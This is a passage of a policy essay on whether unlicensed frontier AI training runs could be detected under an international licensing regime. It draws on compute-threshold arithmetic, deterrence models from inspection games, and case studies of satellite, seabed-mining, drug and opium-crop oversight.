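# Can unlicensed AI training be seen? Observability as a condition for international licensing

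## Why a licence depends on finding those who act without one

International licensing means that an activity may go ahead only after an international body, or a state acting under agreed international rules, has approved it. Governments already apply different forms of it to satellites, seabed mining and the trade in controlled drugs and wildlife. No such licence exists for artificial intelligence (AI). Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, counted 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorted the possible institutions into seven models, one of which would enforce standards or restrictions. Several later proposals would require approval before anyone trains a very powerful AI system.

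A licence binds the people who apply for it, but whether it binds anyone else depends on observability, meaning how readily outsiders can learn that an activity is taking place, who is doing it and whether it is licensed. Negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other states had difficulty detecting them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn of a similar problem for AI in *How to Catch a GPU*: if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, they will monitor only the computing power that its owners choose to show them.

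### Training, chips and data centers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer's software runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the cycle over an enormous body of text, code or other data. After this main stage, called pre-training, developers usually train the model further for particular tasks (post-training). Inference is using the finished model to answer users, and it can run on the same machines as training. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable AI models of its time.

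Training an AI model requires AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic involved. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100 and count them in "H100-equivalents". A large training run links thousands of chips inside a data center, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a developer must report a training run or get a licence for it.

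Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They can limit computation instead, because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that many researchers also favour this measure because the hardware is physical, comes from few suppliers and is easy to count.

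### What the licence would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written such a rule out in treaty language. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Their aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. Their draft sorts training runs by size:

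- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run to an international technical body before it starts, and hand over the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors for the United States and China, physically present at the site, must both approve in writing. The technical body can later order a pause.
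- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited, apart from exceptions that the technical body may authorize for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. For further training of models that already exist, the ban begins at 10²³.

The middle band is a licence in the full sense. For frontier runs, the draft is closer to a ban with exceptions, because 10²⁴ FLOP is a low ceiling. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025. Other proposals would license frontier training. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training only above 10²⁷. Domestic law has also used high thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a special category, and a US executive order under President Biden required developers to report runs above 10²⁶.

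Small drafting choices change what "unlicensed" means. In a parallel version of the MIRI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It book website, 30 days of silence from the international agency count as approval, although the agency can extend the period. Under that rule, an overseer who finds a run without a signed permit has not necessarily found a violation, because the agency may have approved the run by not responding.

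The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the state has declared. States would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. An undeclared site is a facility that holds regulated chips but has not been reported by its owner or government.

### From a threshold to machines and days

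A number like 10²⁶ means little to an inspector until someone converts it into equipment. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft treaty takes as its standard. Real runs fall short of that peak, partly because chips wait for data from one another, and the figures here assume 40% of it. The running time is then

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 990 trillion × 0.4)

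Ten thousand H100s deliver about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at this rate, so they need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand need about 29 days.

| H100s in use | 10²² FLOP (report and approval) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

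Different assumptions change these numbers by a factor of two or three. Scher and colleagues assume a less precise 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the speed, and chips running at 50% of their peak. At that rate, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Their draft sets its cutoff at 16 chips partly because a small unmonitored cluster could cross the reporting threshold, but using one to break the ban would be impractical.

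A developer who uses few chips must therefore train for a long time, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 1,000 chips would take so long that the model would be obsolete when it finished. This helps an overseer, because an unlicensed developer has to build a large and expensive facility. But a site with 100,000 chips, shown in the bottom row of the table, could complete a run above the draft's ban in a working day, between two legitimate jobs. An overseer may know where such a site is without knowing what its chips ran on a given day.

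### What an overseer has to learn

"Detection" covers several findings, and an overseer needs all of them before it can act against an unlicensed run:

- **Something is happening.** The activity has to leave a signature, which is a physical or documentary trace such as heat, power use or a customs record.
- **It is the regulated activity.** A hall full of AI chips may be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or doing scientific work.
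- **Who is responsible.** One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may be renting them from abroad.
- **There is no licence.** The overseer needs a list of approved runs and some way of matching what it has found to an entry on the list.
- **There is still time to act.** A finding that arrives after the developer has finished and copied the model may support a penalty, but it no longer prevents anything.

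Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for warning signs that are "early" and "reliable", and distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. The distinction matters because licensing can fail if a state hides a data center or if a developer runs an unapproved job in a registered one.

What is hardest to find out depends on the violator. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) distinguishes covert state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics or other poorly funded researchers. The paper is about research bans, but the same distinction applies to training. An overseer already knows who an established company is and where it operates, but must find out what its chips are computing. A covert state project may have a secret data center and skilled security staff, so the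 overseer must first establish that it exists. Small groups can use clusters too small for any known method to find reliably, though such clusters are also far too slow for a frontier run.

### When cheating stops paying

An overseer does not have to catch every violator in order to deter most of them. Suppose that a company or state gets nothing extra from obeying the rule. If it trains without a licence and nobody notices, it gains G. If the overseer catches it, it loses L. With a probability p of being caught, the expected result of cheating is

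(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is below zero, so that cheating does not pay, when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties. If a violator gains 10 when undetected and loses 30 when caught, cheating is not worthwhile once the probability of detection, p, exceeds 10/40, or 0.25. An overseer that would catch one violator in three is therefore good enough. If the loss is only 2, a fine that a rich company can absorb, p has to exceed 10/12, or about 0.83. Few inspectorates could detect violations that reliably, but severe penalties can make up for weak detection.

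In this formula, p is the chance of making every finding in the chain. If an overseer had a 90% chance of making each of the five findings, given that it had made the earlier ones, its chance of making all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That is high enough in the example with the heavy penalty, but too low in the other.

The formula includes a loss for a violator that is caught, but someone has to impose that loss. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open. The MIRI draft proposes escalating responses, from trade restrictions to, in the extreme case, a military attack on a facility, but a government may doubt that its rival would go very far. If a violator expects no response, L is close to zero and even near-certain detection will not deter it. G is also very large for a state that believes advanced AI will bring lasting dominance. If G is 100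 and L is 30, p must exceed 0.77 to deter it.

The formula is too pessimistic in some ways because it leaves out that people obey laws for reasons other than the expected punishment, and that investors avoid illegal ventures. Scher guesses, speculatively by his own account, that criminalization would cut the total effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. That guess is about a whole research community, and it is least useful for a determined government running a secret project.

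False accusations weaken deterrence, because a party that complies may still be accused. If a detection method wrongly flags a share α of innocent cases (the false alarm rate), and an innocent party loses f from each false alarm, the condition becomes p > (G + αf) ÷ (G + L). With the gain of 10 and loss of 30, a 20% false alarm rate and a loss of 10 per false alarm raise the required probability from 0.25 to 0.30. Avenhaus also finds that when everyone complies, inspections yield only false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop, and then cheating pays again. Avenhaus proposes that the inspector commit publicly and credibly to continued inspection at a stated false alarm rate.

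The most serious omission for AI is time. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, from the same branch of game theory, introduces a "critical time" within which the inspector must detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives. The speed of detection affects how much a violator gains as well as its probability of being caught. In Aarne and Petrie's model (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025), a state that breaks an agreement first has only about an even chance of winning the resulting race if its rival notices quickly, and a much better chance if it can build a lead in secret.

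Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a numerical example of this for an imagined pause between two AI powers. Each country gets 2.5 if both observe the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes the race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so by the formula above the required probability of timely detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If the rival has 12 months to respond, monitoring is sufficient if it would uncover a secret program after 31 months on average. However, the response time shrinks during the pause, because chips accumulate and a program that starts later catches up faster. After two years the response time is less than six months, and monitoring has to be about twice as intensive.

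Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so they don't show what real governments want. But the example does show that monitoring can deter cheating without reliably preventing it. At the 32% level, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. That rate may be acceptable for a rule that still serves its purpose after an occasional breach, but it is far too high if, as Scher and colleagues think, even one superintelligence built outside the rules would be a catastrophe. Cutting the chance of success to 5% within the same 12 months would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is more than four times what either country in Gan's example would agree to pay for.

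### Four views of what follows

One view is that observability must come before licensing. Wasil and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to accept rules that they can verify. On this view, a licence that nobody can check also penalizes honest developers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, similarly argues that almost any limit on AI development fails if developers can do the prohibited work on computing power that nobody effectively monitors.

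A more optimistic view is that frontier training is already visible because it needs sites too large to hide. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide.

Others reply that training can be hidden unless states agree to make it visible through declarations, inspections and chip tracking. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that frontier development can be put under constraints that independent auditors can check.

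The remaining view is that politics matters more than visibility. A government may see a violation and choose not to respond, or it may refuse the inspections that would make its own compliance visible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the second problem, in which a state may prefer an arms race to verification that threatens to expose security secrets.

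## Satellites and seabed mining: activities that are visible where they happen

People who want observability to come before licensing can point to activities that nobody can carry out in secret. A radio transmitter is useful only if its signal reaches a receiver, and anyone else in range can pick up the same signal. A ship that mines the deep sea floor has to stay above the deposit for weeks. In both cases, a violator cannot remove the signature without giving up the activity. The overseer also gets help from those affected, since a broadcaster whose programme disappears under someone else's signal will complain without waiting for an inspector.

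On this view, such regimes need little force. By the deterrence condition above, even a modest penalty outweighs the gain from cheating when detection is close to certain. There are also few suspects, because few organizations can put satellites into orbit or mine at a depth of 4 km. If the argument is right, unlicensed satellite services and seabed mines should be rare, and any that appear should stop soon after someone notices them.

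### Finding a transmitter

A monitoring station has an antenna, a receiver that steps through the radio frequencies, and a list of who may use each one. A transmission appears as a rise in power above the background noise. Engineers compare its frequency, bandwidth and signal type with the list, and investigate if nothing matches. The comparison is fairly easy because a radio licence specifies all three.

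To locate the source, a station can use several antennas side by side. The wave reaches them at slightly different moments, which gives its direction, and the bearings from two stations cross at the transmitter. An error of one degree shifts the line by about 1.7 km at a distance of 100 km, so a team usually has to drive closer and measure again. Another method compares arrival times at distant stations. If the signal reaches one station a time Δt before another, its source is closer to the first by

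difference in distance = speed of light × Δt

A radio signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond. The difference between its arrival times at two stations places the source on a curve on the map, and a third station gives a second curve that crosses the first.

Engineers can use a version of this to locate someone who is jamming a satellite from the ground. The jammer's dish points at one satellite but leaks a little power towards a neighbouring one, and both satellites relay the signal back to Earth. The two copies differ in arrival time and, because the satellites move differently, in frequency. Each difference places the jammer on a curve on the Earth's surface, and the jammer is near the point where the two curves cross.

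Narrow beams are harder to find. A dish aimed at the sky sends very little power along the ground, and a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the dish sends 1,000 times less power sideways than upwards, a receiver on the ground has to be about 32 times closer than one in the beam to pick up the signal, even without hills or buildings in between.

### What the ITU can do with a complaint

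The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Under a treaty called the Radio Regulations, anyone operating a transmitter needs a licence from the responsible government. The ITU does not issue these licences, but it keeps an international register of the frequencies that governments have assigned. It relies on its members' monitoring stations and has no network of its own.

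A government that suffers harmful interference first writes to the government responsible for the source, using a standard form that gives the frequency, times and any bearings. If that fails, it can ask the ITU's radio bureau for help and then take the case to the Radio Regulations Board.

Interference sometimes stops after a complaint. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), which covers the board's meeting of June and July 2026, describes a case in which the United Kingdom had reported interference on a shortwave frequency used by the BBC. China ran a monitoring campaign and heard only the BBC's own broadcast. British engineers, who had checked the frequency daily since 26 March, also found no further interference. The board thanked both governments. It is unclear whether the complaint ended the interference.

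Other cases from the same meeting went less well. Lithuania reported continuing disruption of satellite navigation and mobile networks near its border with the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and Russia did not reply. Russia used satellite monitoring to argue that interference with its Yamal 402 satellite came from Ukraine. The board urged each accused government to follow the rules and asked Ukraine to investigate any continued interference.

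Failures also occur between states that are not hostile to each other. Italian FM radio stations have long interfered with those of neighbouring countries, most of which are fellow members of the European Union. Everyone involved knows where the stations are. The board said it was deeply disappointed and told Italy to stop licensing stations that it had not coordinated with its neighbours. So a station can have a valid national licence and still break the international rules.

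The board's one strong power is to remove a satellite network from the register if its frequencies are not in use. At the same meeting, it ordered the removal of the Chinese network BLMIT-1 after China did not answer a request for proof that the satellite was operating, or two reminders.

### Swarm: a launch after a refusal

In 2017 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve four experimental satellites, each measuring 10 × 10 × 2.8 cm. The FCC refused that December because it feared that other operators could not reliably track and avoid such small objects.

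An Indian rocket carried the satellites into orbit anyway in January 2018. India's space agency announced the launch and listed four small American communication satellites among the passengers, but did not name their owner. In March, a journalist writing in the magazine IEEE Spectrum used documents to connect them to Swarm and to the refused application. The launch was therefore public on the day, but it took about two months for the public to learn who was responsible and that there was no licence.

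The FCC's investigators then found that ground stations in Georgia had exchanged signals with the satellites for more than a week, and that Swarm had earlier run unauthorized tests with weather balloons. In December 2018 Swarm admitted the violations, agreed to pay $900,000 and accepted closer supervision, including a requirement to notify the FCC before future launches.

The penalty came too late to prevent the launch, and it was small for a company that raised $25 million from investors a month later. The FCC had more leverage through its power to refuse Swarm's next application. Swarm needed many more satellites and access to American customers to carry out its business plan, so it returned to the licensing system, and in 2019 the FCC approved a network of 150 satellites. SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021. The threat of refusal works on a company that intends to keep applying for licenses, but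 it works much less well on one that needs to succeed only once.

### Starlink in Iran: a known signal that continued

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Customers connect through a terminal, a flat antenna small enough to carry under one arm. Naharnet's *Iran calls seized Starlink devices 'spoils of war'* (2026) reports that Iran has never allowed the import of these terminals and that its authorities routinely confiscate them. Under the Radio Regulations, a terminal needs authorization from the country in which it operates. The government that registered the satellite system must help stop unauthorized use. For Starlink, this was mainly Norway, with the United States as an associated government.

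Iran's complaint has been before the Radio Regulations Board since March 2023. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records a disagreement over who could see the Starlink terminals. Iran said it could not find them all because they were small and portable and the country is large and mountainous. The board accepted that this was difficult but criticized Iran for not describing what it had tried. Norway and the United States replied in early 2025 that Iran had provided no evidence that it had detected any terminal.

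The operator can locate terminals much more easily than the Iranian police can, because its network needs a terminal's approximate location to serve it. Norway relayed the operator's objection that checking every terminal worldwide was impracticable. The board was not persuaded, because Starlink had disabled unauthorized terminals in several other countries. In late 2025 it noted that Starlink had recently found and switched off more than 2,500 terminals in one area. SpaceX had given the same figure for terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. Disabling terminals in Uganda took 24 hours, according to a January 2026 headline in Space Intel Report, a trade news service.

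The disagreement then moved from facts to law. Norway would not order its operator to act because the rules did not explicitly require it, and the United States argued that the board was exceeding its mandate. The board answered that the rules implied a duty to use whatever means were available, since governments had adopted the rules to stop unauthorized transmissions. The American and Norwegian reading has some merit, because the text does not mention remote disabling. But as the board pointed out, the rule would be nearly useless if a government had to find every terminal before the operator did anything.

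In March 2026 the board found that Norway was breaking its obligations, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a punishment. Iran asked for a suspension again that summer and got the same answer, according to the ITU, which also recorded that neither Norway nor the United States had replied. This contrasts oddly with BLMIT-1, because a government can lose its place in the register for ignoring questions about an apparently idle satellite but not for ignoring findings about an active, unauthorized service.

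The board can still publish its findings, and it has put the case on a dedicated web page despite both governments' concerns. It will also report the problem to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments can revise the rules. The conference is due to open on 18 October 2027, more than four and a half years after the board first took up the complaint.

Iran was still protesting on 4 October 2026, when it summoned Norway's ambassador, according to Press TV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026). The Iranian state media report presents the service as a tool of American and Israeli espionage. Activists, by contrast, said they used the terminals to get online when the authorities cut communications during the protests of January 2026. A government that sympathizes with them has a reason to leave the service running, whatever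 the Radio Regulations require.

Iran has also tried to enforce its ban itself. An Iranian official quoted in APA's *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate target* (2026) said that the country had disrupted Starlink in January. In late November the Washington Post reported that Iran's own military had used Starlink after US forces disrupted its other communications. Iran's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but called seized equipment "lawful spoils", according to Reuters' *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'* (2026). SpaceX denied that Iran had used the service, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (2026). Even when an operator can locate a signal, outsiders may disagree about who is using it.

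### A mining ship on station

Deep-sea mining companies seek nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Large fields of them cover the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico, more than 4 km down. A tracked vehicle collects the nodules and a long pipe lifts them to a ship. In a 2022 trial for The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, the 228-metre ship Hidden Gem brought up about 3,000 tonnes.

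A ship mining the seabed is easy to spot because it stays over a small area for weeks, moving at walking pace or less, while supply vessels come and go. A safety treaty requires large ships on international voyages to carry an Automatic Identification System transmitter, which broadcasts their identity, position and speed every few seconds while they are moving. Satellites collect these signals, so an analyst can identify a ship that moves slowly back and forth over a nodule field.

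A captain can switch the transmitter off or enter a false identity. Researchers who compared public tracking records with satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 found that about three quarters of the industrial fishing vessels in the images were missing from the records. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, which works at night and through cloud, and a steel hull shows up brightly against the sea. In an image with a resolution of 20 metres, a ship as long as Hidden Gem is about 11 pixels long.

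Routine radar coverage of the open ocean is thin, so the overseer has to know where to look. Geological maps help, because the valuable nodule fields cover only part of the ocean floor. The ore also has to come ashore, and every cargo needs a port and a smelter. A mine producing a million tonnes a year would fill 20 bulk carriers of 50,000 tonnes each. A company could therefore hardly hide a commercial mine, though it might hide a short test in a remote area.

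An observer can see a ship without knowing what it is doing. In the summer of 1974 the Hughes Glomar Explorer spent more than a month at one spot in the North Pacific, supposedly to test equipment for mining nodules. Soviet vessels watched it at close range, but the CIA was actually using it to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The cover story held because real mining would have looked much the same from outside. An overseer today would have similar trouble telling commercial mining from a licensed test or a survey.

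The consequences of mining are even harder to observe. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves, so no satellite can photograph the sea floor at 4 km or measure the cloud of sediment that a collector stirs up. An inspector who wants to know how much ground a company has stripped, or whether it has stayed out of a protected zone, needs underwater vehicles, instruments on the sea floor or the company's own records. Scientists can find evidence of damage decades later, but by then it is too late to prevent it. Those who returned in 2023 to the site of a 1979 mining test could still see the tracks.

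### The Metals Company applies elsewhere

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea places the minerals beneath international waters under the International Seabed Authority (ISA). A company may mine there only with an ISA contract and the sponsorship of a member state. The ISA has issued about 30 contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining, because its members have not agreed on the rules.

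The Metals Company has subsidiaries with ISA exploration contracts, but in April 2025 its US subsidiary applied to the United States for permission to explore and mine in international waters. President Trump had ordered officials to speed up such approvals days earlier. The United States has never joined the convention, and a 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies for both activities.

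The Metals Company announced its plans to investors, so there was nothing to detect. Its *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the US government's official journal had published a combined application for exploration and mining. NOAA then certified an exploration application, a step before the licence. On 9 November the company said that it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Investors evidently valued the American permit more than they feared the ISA's response.

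A second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., has followed the same route and passed an early stage of NOAA's review in June, according to *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026). Further applications are pending.

Whether such mining would count as "unlicensed" depends on whose licences are recognized. The ISA and most of its members hold that nobody may mine international waters without an ISA contract, while the US government holds that a country outside the convention can authorize its own companies. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026), an opinion piece, describes the American policy as letting companies bypass UN protections. Better satellite images would not settle this dispute, since both sides agree about who wants to mine and where. A state that stays outside an agreement on AI could likewise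 issue its own licences for frontier training and publish them all.

The ship and the site are public, but the effects of mining are still not visible. On 30 September, two conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification, arguing that the agency withheld studies of the project's effects and information on whether the company qualifies for a licence (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). This is one side's claim, but it concerns the part of the activity that outsiders cannot check from above.

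The ISA can suspend or end the exploration contracts of the company's subsidiaries, but it cannot revoke an American permit and has no ships to stop a mining vessel. Its member states have more leverage. The convention forbids them to recognize mining rights obtained outside its rules, and the company depends on partners in their territory. Hidden Gem belongs to Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, and a smelter in Japan has processed nodules in tests. Either government could make the project much more difficult, but it would have to act against a business at home and risk a quarrel with Washington.

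### Why detection was not enough

Both regimes support the claim that activity is easy to detect when it involves few actors and produces strong signatures. An overseer can use existing satellites to track the handful of ships able to mine nodules. For Starlink, the number of actors depends on whether one counts terminals or operators. Iran faces a great many small terminals, but one company controls the network they all use.

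The prediction that violations would soon stop was less accurate. Swarm paid a penalty because the regulator that discovered the violation also had authority over the company. In each of the other two cases, the government with that authority either did not want to use it or supported the activity.

The deterrence condition can take this into account. Let q be the chance that somebody imposes the penalty once the overseer has detected a violation, and suppose that a violator who goes unpunished keeps the whole gain. Cheating then stops paying only when

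p × q > G ÷ (G + L)

In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the right-hand side is 0.25. If an overseer detects every violation but only one in ten is penalised, the chance of a penalty is only 0.1, which is too low to deter anyone. For an AI licence, the chance of finding an unlicensed training run must therefore be multiplied by the chance that a government with power over the developer will act on the finding.

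## Drugs and wildlife: goods that are seen mainly when they cross a border

A satellite service or a mining ship can be detected for as long as it operates. Officials may get only one good chance to detect a drug shipment or a smuggled parrot, when it crosses a border, and they often know little about where it came from or where it is going. Licensing can still be useful when violators can hide. Governments have licensed the drug and wildlife trades for decades, and these systems work fairly well for the traders who use them, although large illegal markets exist alongside them.

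### How two governments check one shipment

Three United Nations treaties restrict narcotic drugs such as morphine, and psychotropic substances such as diazepam (Valium), to medical and scientific use. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 experts based in Vienna, monitors compliance. The main check on trade is older than the UN: the League of Nations' *Studies and Documents Regarding the Working of the System of Import Certificates* (1935) traces it to a convention of 1925. For a country that buys all its morphine abroad, it works like this:

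1. The government estimates its needs for the coming year, say 200 kg for hospitals and 20 kg to build up stocks. The INCB confirms the total of 220 kg, or sets a figure itself if the government sends none.
2. A company that wants to import 40 kg applies to its own government for an import authorization.
3. The exporting government checks that this document is genuine and that the order fits within the 220 kg. Only then does it issue an export authorization.
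4. One copy travels with the morphine and another goes to the importing government, which returns it with a note of the amount that arrived.
5. Both governments report their yearly trade to the INCB, which compares the two sets of figures.

Each step blocks a different kind of diversion (the movement of licensed goods into unlicensed hands). A forged import authorization or an order far larger than the country needs should fail at step 3. If thieves take 10 kg on the way, one government reports 40 kg sent and the other reports 30 kg received. According to the WTO's guide to these rules, customs officers can also detain a consignment that has no papers.

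The best evidence that matching works comes from a gap in the early rules. The 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances did not require authorizations for many common sedatives, and traffickers diverted them from lawful trade on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s. The UN then asked governments to extend the system to these drugs. All major trading countries have now done so, and the INCB knows of only one diversion of psychotropic substances from international trade in recent years. Diversion of lawfully made narcotics is "very low", according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). The INCB is judging its own system and can count only the diversions that somebody found, but diversion on the scale of the 1970s would be hard to miss.

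The checks also produce many false alarms. In its report for 2024, the INCB describes 745 significant mismatches in 2022 trade figures for psychotropic substances. It wrote to 114 governments about them, and 65 replied. For narcotics, it questioned 32 countries about their 2023 trade, and the 21 that answered mostly blamed clerical errors, mislabelled entries or confusion over transit countries. These inquiries began in June 2024, so a real theft might come to light more than a year afterwards. Preventing diversion therefore depends on the authorizations in steps 2 and 3, which officials check before the goods leave.

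At a UN meeting in March 2026, the United States complained that fewer than half of states had sent their estimates on time and a quarter had sent none, according to observers' notes in CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026). The INCB can set the missing estimates, as it did for 33 countries in 2024, but it has to guess at needs that the government has not worked out.

### Production that never meets the paperwork

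Matching the two governments' authorizations shows when drugs have left the lawful channel. It does not detect a farmer selling opium to a trafficker, because that opium was never in the lawful channel and the governments' totals still agree. It also misses much of what happens after a lawful shipment arrives, such as a doctor selling prescriptions.

This explains how diversion can be rare while illegal drug use grows. About 331 million people used illegal drugs in 2024, 34% more than ten years earlier, according to UN figures cited by the Transform Drug Policy Foundation, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs.

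Governments have tried to control hidden drug production by monitoring its ingredients. A 1988 treaty covers precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. The INCB runs an online system where exporting countries can notify importing countries of planned shipments. In 2025, more than 190 countries and territories used it to monitor over 34,000 shipments, according to UN News (2026). In March 2025, officials used it to stop 3 tons of a fentanyl precursor, which the UN Information Service says could have made 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl.

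Precursors are harder to control than morphine because many have ordinary industrial uses, and illicit manufacturers can switch to another when one becomes hard to get. The chemical in that shipment had been under international control for only about three months. According to CND Blog, the European Union told the March 2026 meeting that criminals needed two years to find alternatives after governments tightened controls on the precursors of amphetamine-type drugs. Controlling ingredients can therefore slow illicit manufacturers down, but officials have to keep adding chemicals to the list.

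### Poppy fields and satellites

Opium poppy is the most visible illegal drug crop because it grows outdoors for months, in fields that satellites can image. Healthy plants reflect near-infrared light strongly, and crops ripen at different times, so analysts compare images from different weeks to tell poppy from wheat. They then multiply the area by an estimated yield to estimate the harvest. They also need people on the ground, because poppy looks different in the mountains of Badakhshan and on the dry plains of Helmand, according to *Why ground information is essential to opium poppy monitoring* (2025) from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). UNODC has surveyed the Afghan crop this way for many years.

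Its surveys recorded one of the largest falls in drug production anywhere. Afghan farmers grew poppy on about 232,000 hectares in 2022, the year the Taliban banned it, and on less than 13,000 in each of the next three years. The price of a kilogram of opium rose from less than $100 before the ban to $570 in 2025, as one would expect if supply had shrunk.

Afghanistan's opium crop partly recovered in 2026. UNODC's latest survey, published on 29 October, estimates more than 43,000 hectares of poppy and just under 1,500 tons of opium, up from about 10,000 hectares and 300 tons in 2025, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026). Farmers have adapted to the Taliban's ban by growing small plots inside cereal fields or walled compounds, and by staggering planting and harvest. In Helmand, more than 90% of the poppy fields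 were concealed, according to the Persian-language Afghan Paper's *تولید تریاک در افغانستان پنج برابر بیشتر شده است* (2026).

These are only the fields that UNODC found, and nobody knows how many it missed. Its satellite images also come too late to show everything farmers planted. UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) reports that 87% of that year's reported eradication came before the images, so the estimate leaves those fields out. The Taliban say they destroyed 22,000 hectares in 2026. If that is true and most of it again came before the images, farmers may have planted as much as 65,000 hectares.

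The Taliban's interior ministry rejects the survey and says cultivation is close to zero, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026). UNODC can publish its estimate but, unlike the Taliban, cannot destroy a crop. The Taliban enforced the ban harshly enough to cut production by well over 90%, but poor farmers still had few other ways to earn a living. Farmers interviewed in Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026) describe debt, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops.

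Some production also moved abroad. Bjelica reports the accounts of two Afghans who had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy. In Myanmar, where civil war has weakened the government, poppy cultivation reached a ten-year high of 53,100 hectares in 2025 (Mishra 2025, *Myanmar*). These shifts did not cancel out the ban's effect. World opium production in 2025 was 2,100 tons, still more than 70% below 2022, according to UNODC's *List of findings*. A survey of Afghanistan alone would have exaggerated the fall, so it helped that surveys like these covered several countries.

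### The same doses from a small laboratory

Chemists can make synthetic opioids indoors from purchased chemicals, without fields of crops, in any country and at any time of year. The INCB (2026) lists the drugs' potency, ease of manufacture and ease of concealment among the reasons they strain the control system.

By a rough calculation, a cargo of fentanyl precursors that fits on one truck can yield about as many doses as the opium harvest from 43,000 hectares. UNODC estimated that the 296 tons of opium from Afghanistan's 2025 harvest could yield 22 to 34 tons of export-quality heroin. At the same rate, the 2026 harvest could yield about 110 to 170 tons. Fentanyl is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin, so 2.2 to 3.4 tons of it would supply about as many doses. The precursor shipment that officials stopped in March 2025 could have made up to 3.3 tons.

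Finished drugs are even easier to hide. According to the INCB, a 2024 operation by 95 national agencies found more than 1.5 million lethal doses of nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids. If a lethal dose is about 2 mg, a figure commonly used for fentanyl, the haul contained about 3 kg of pure drug.

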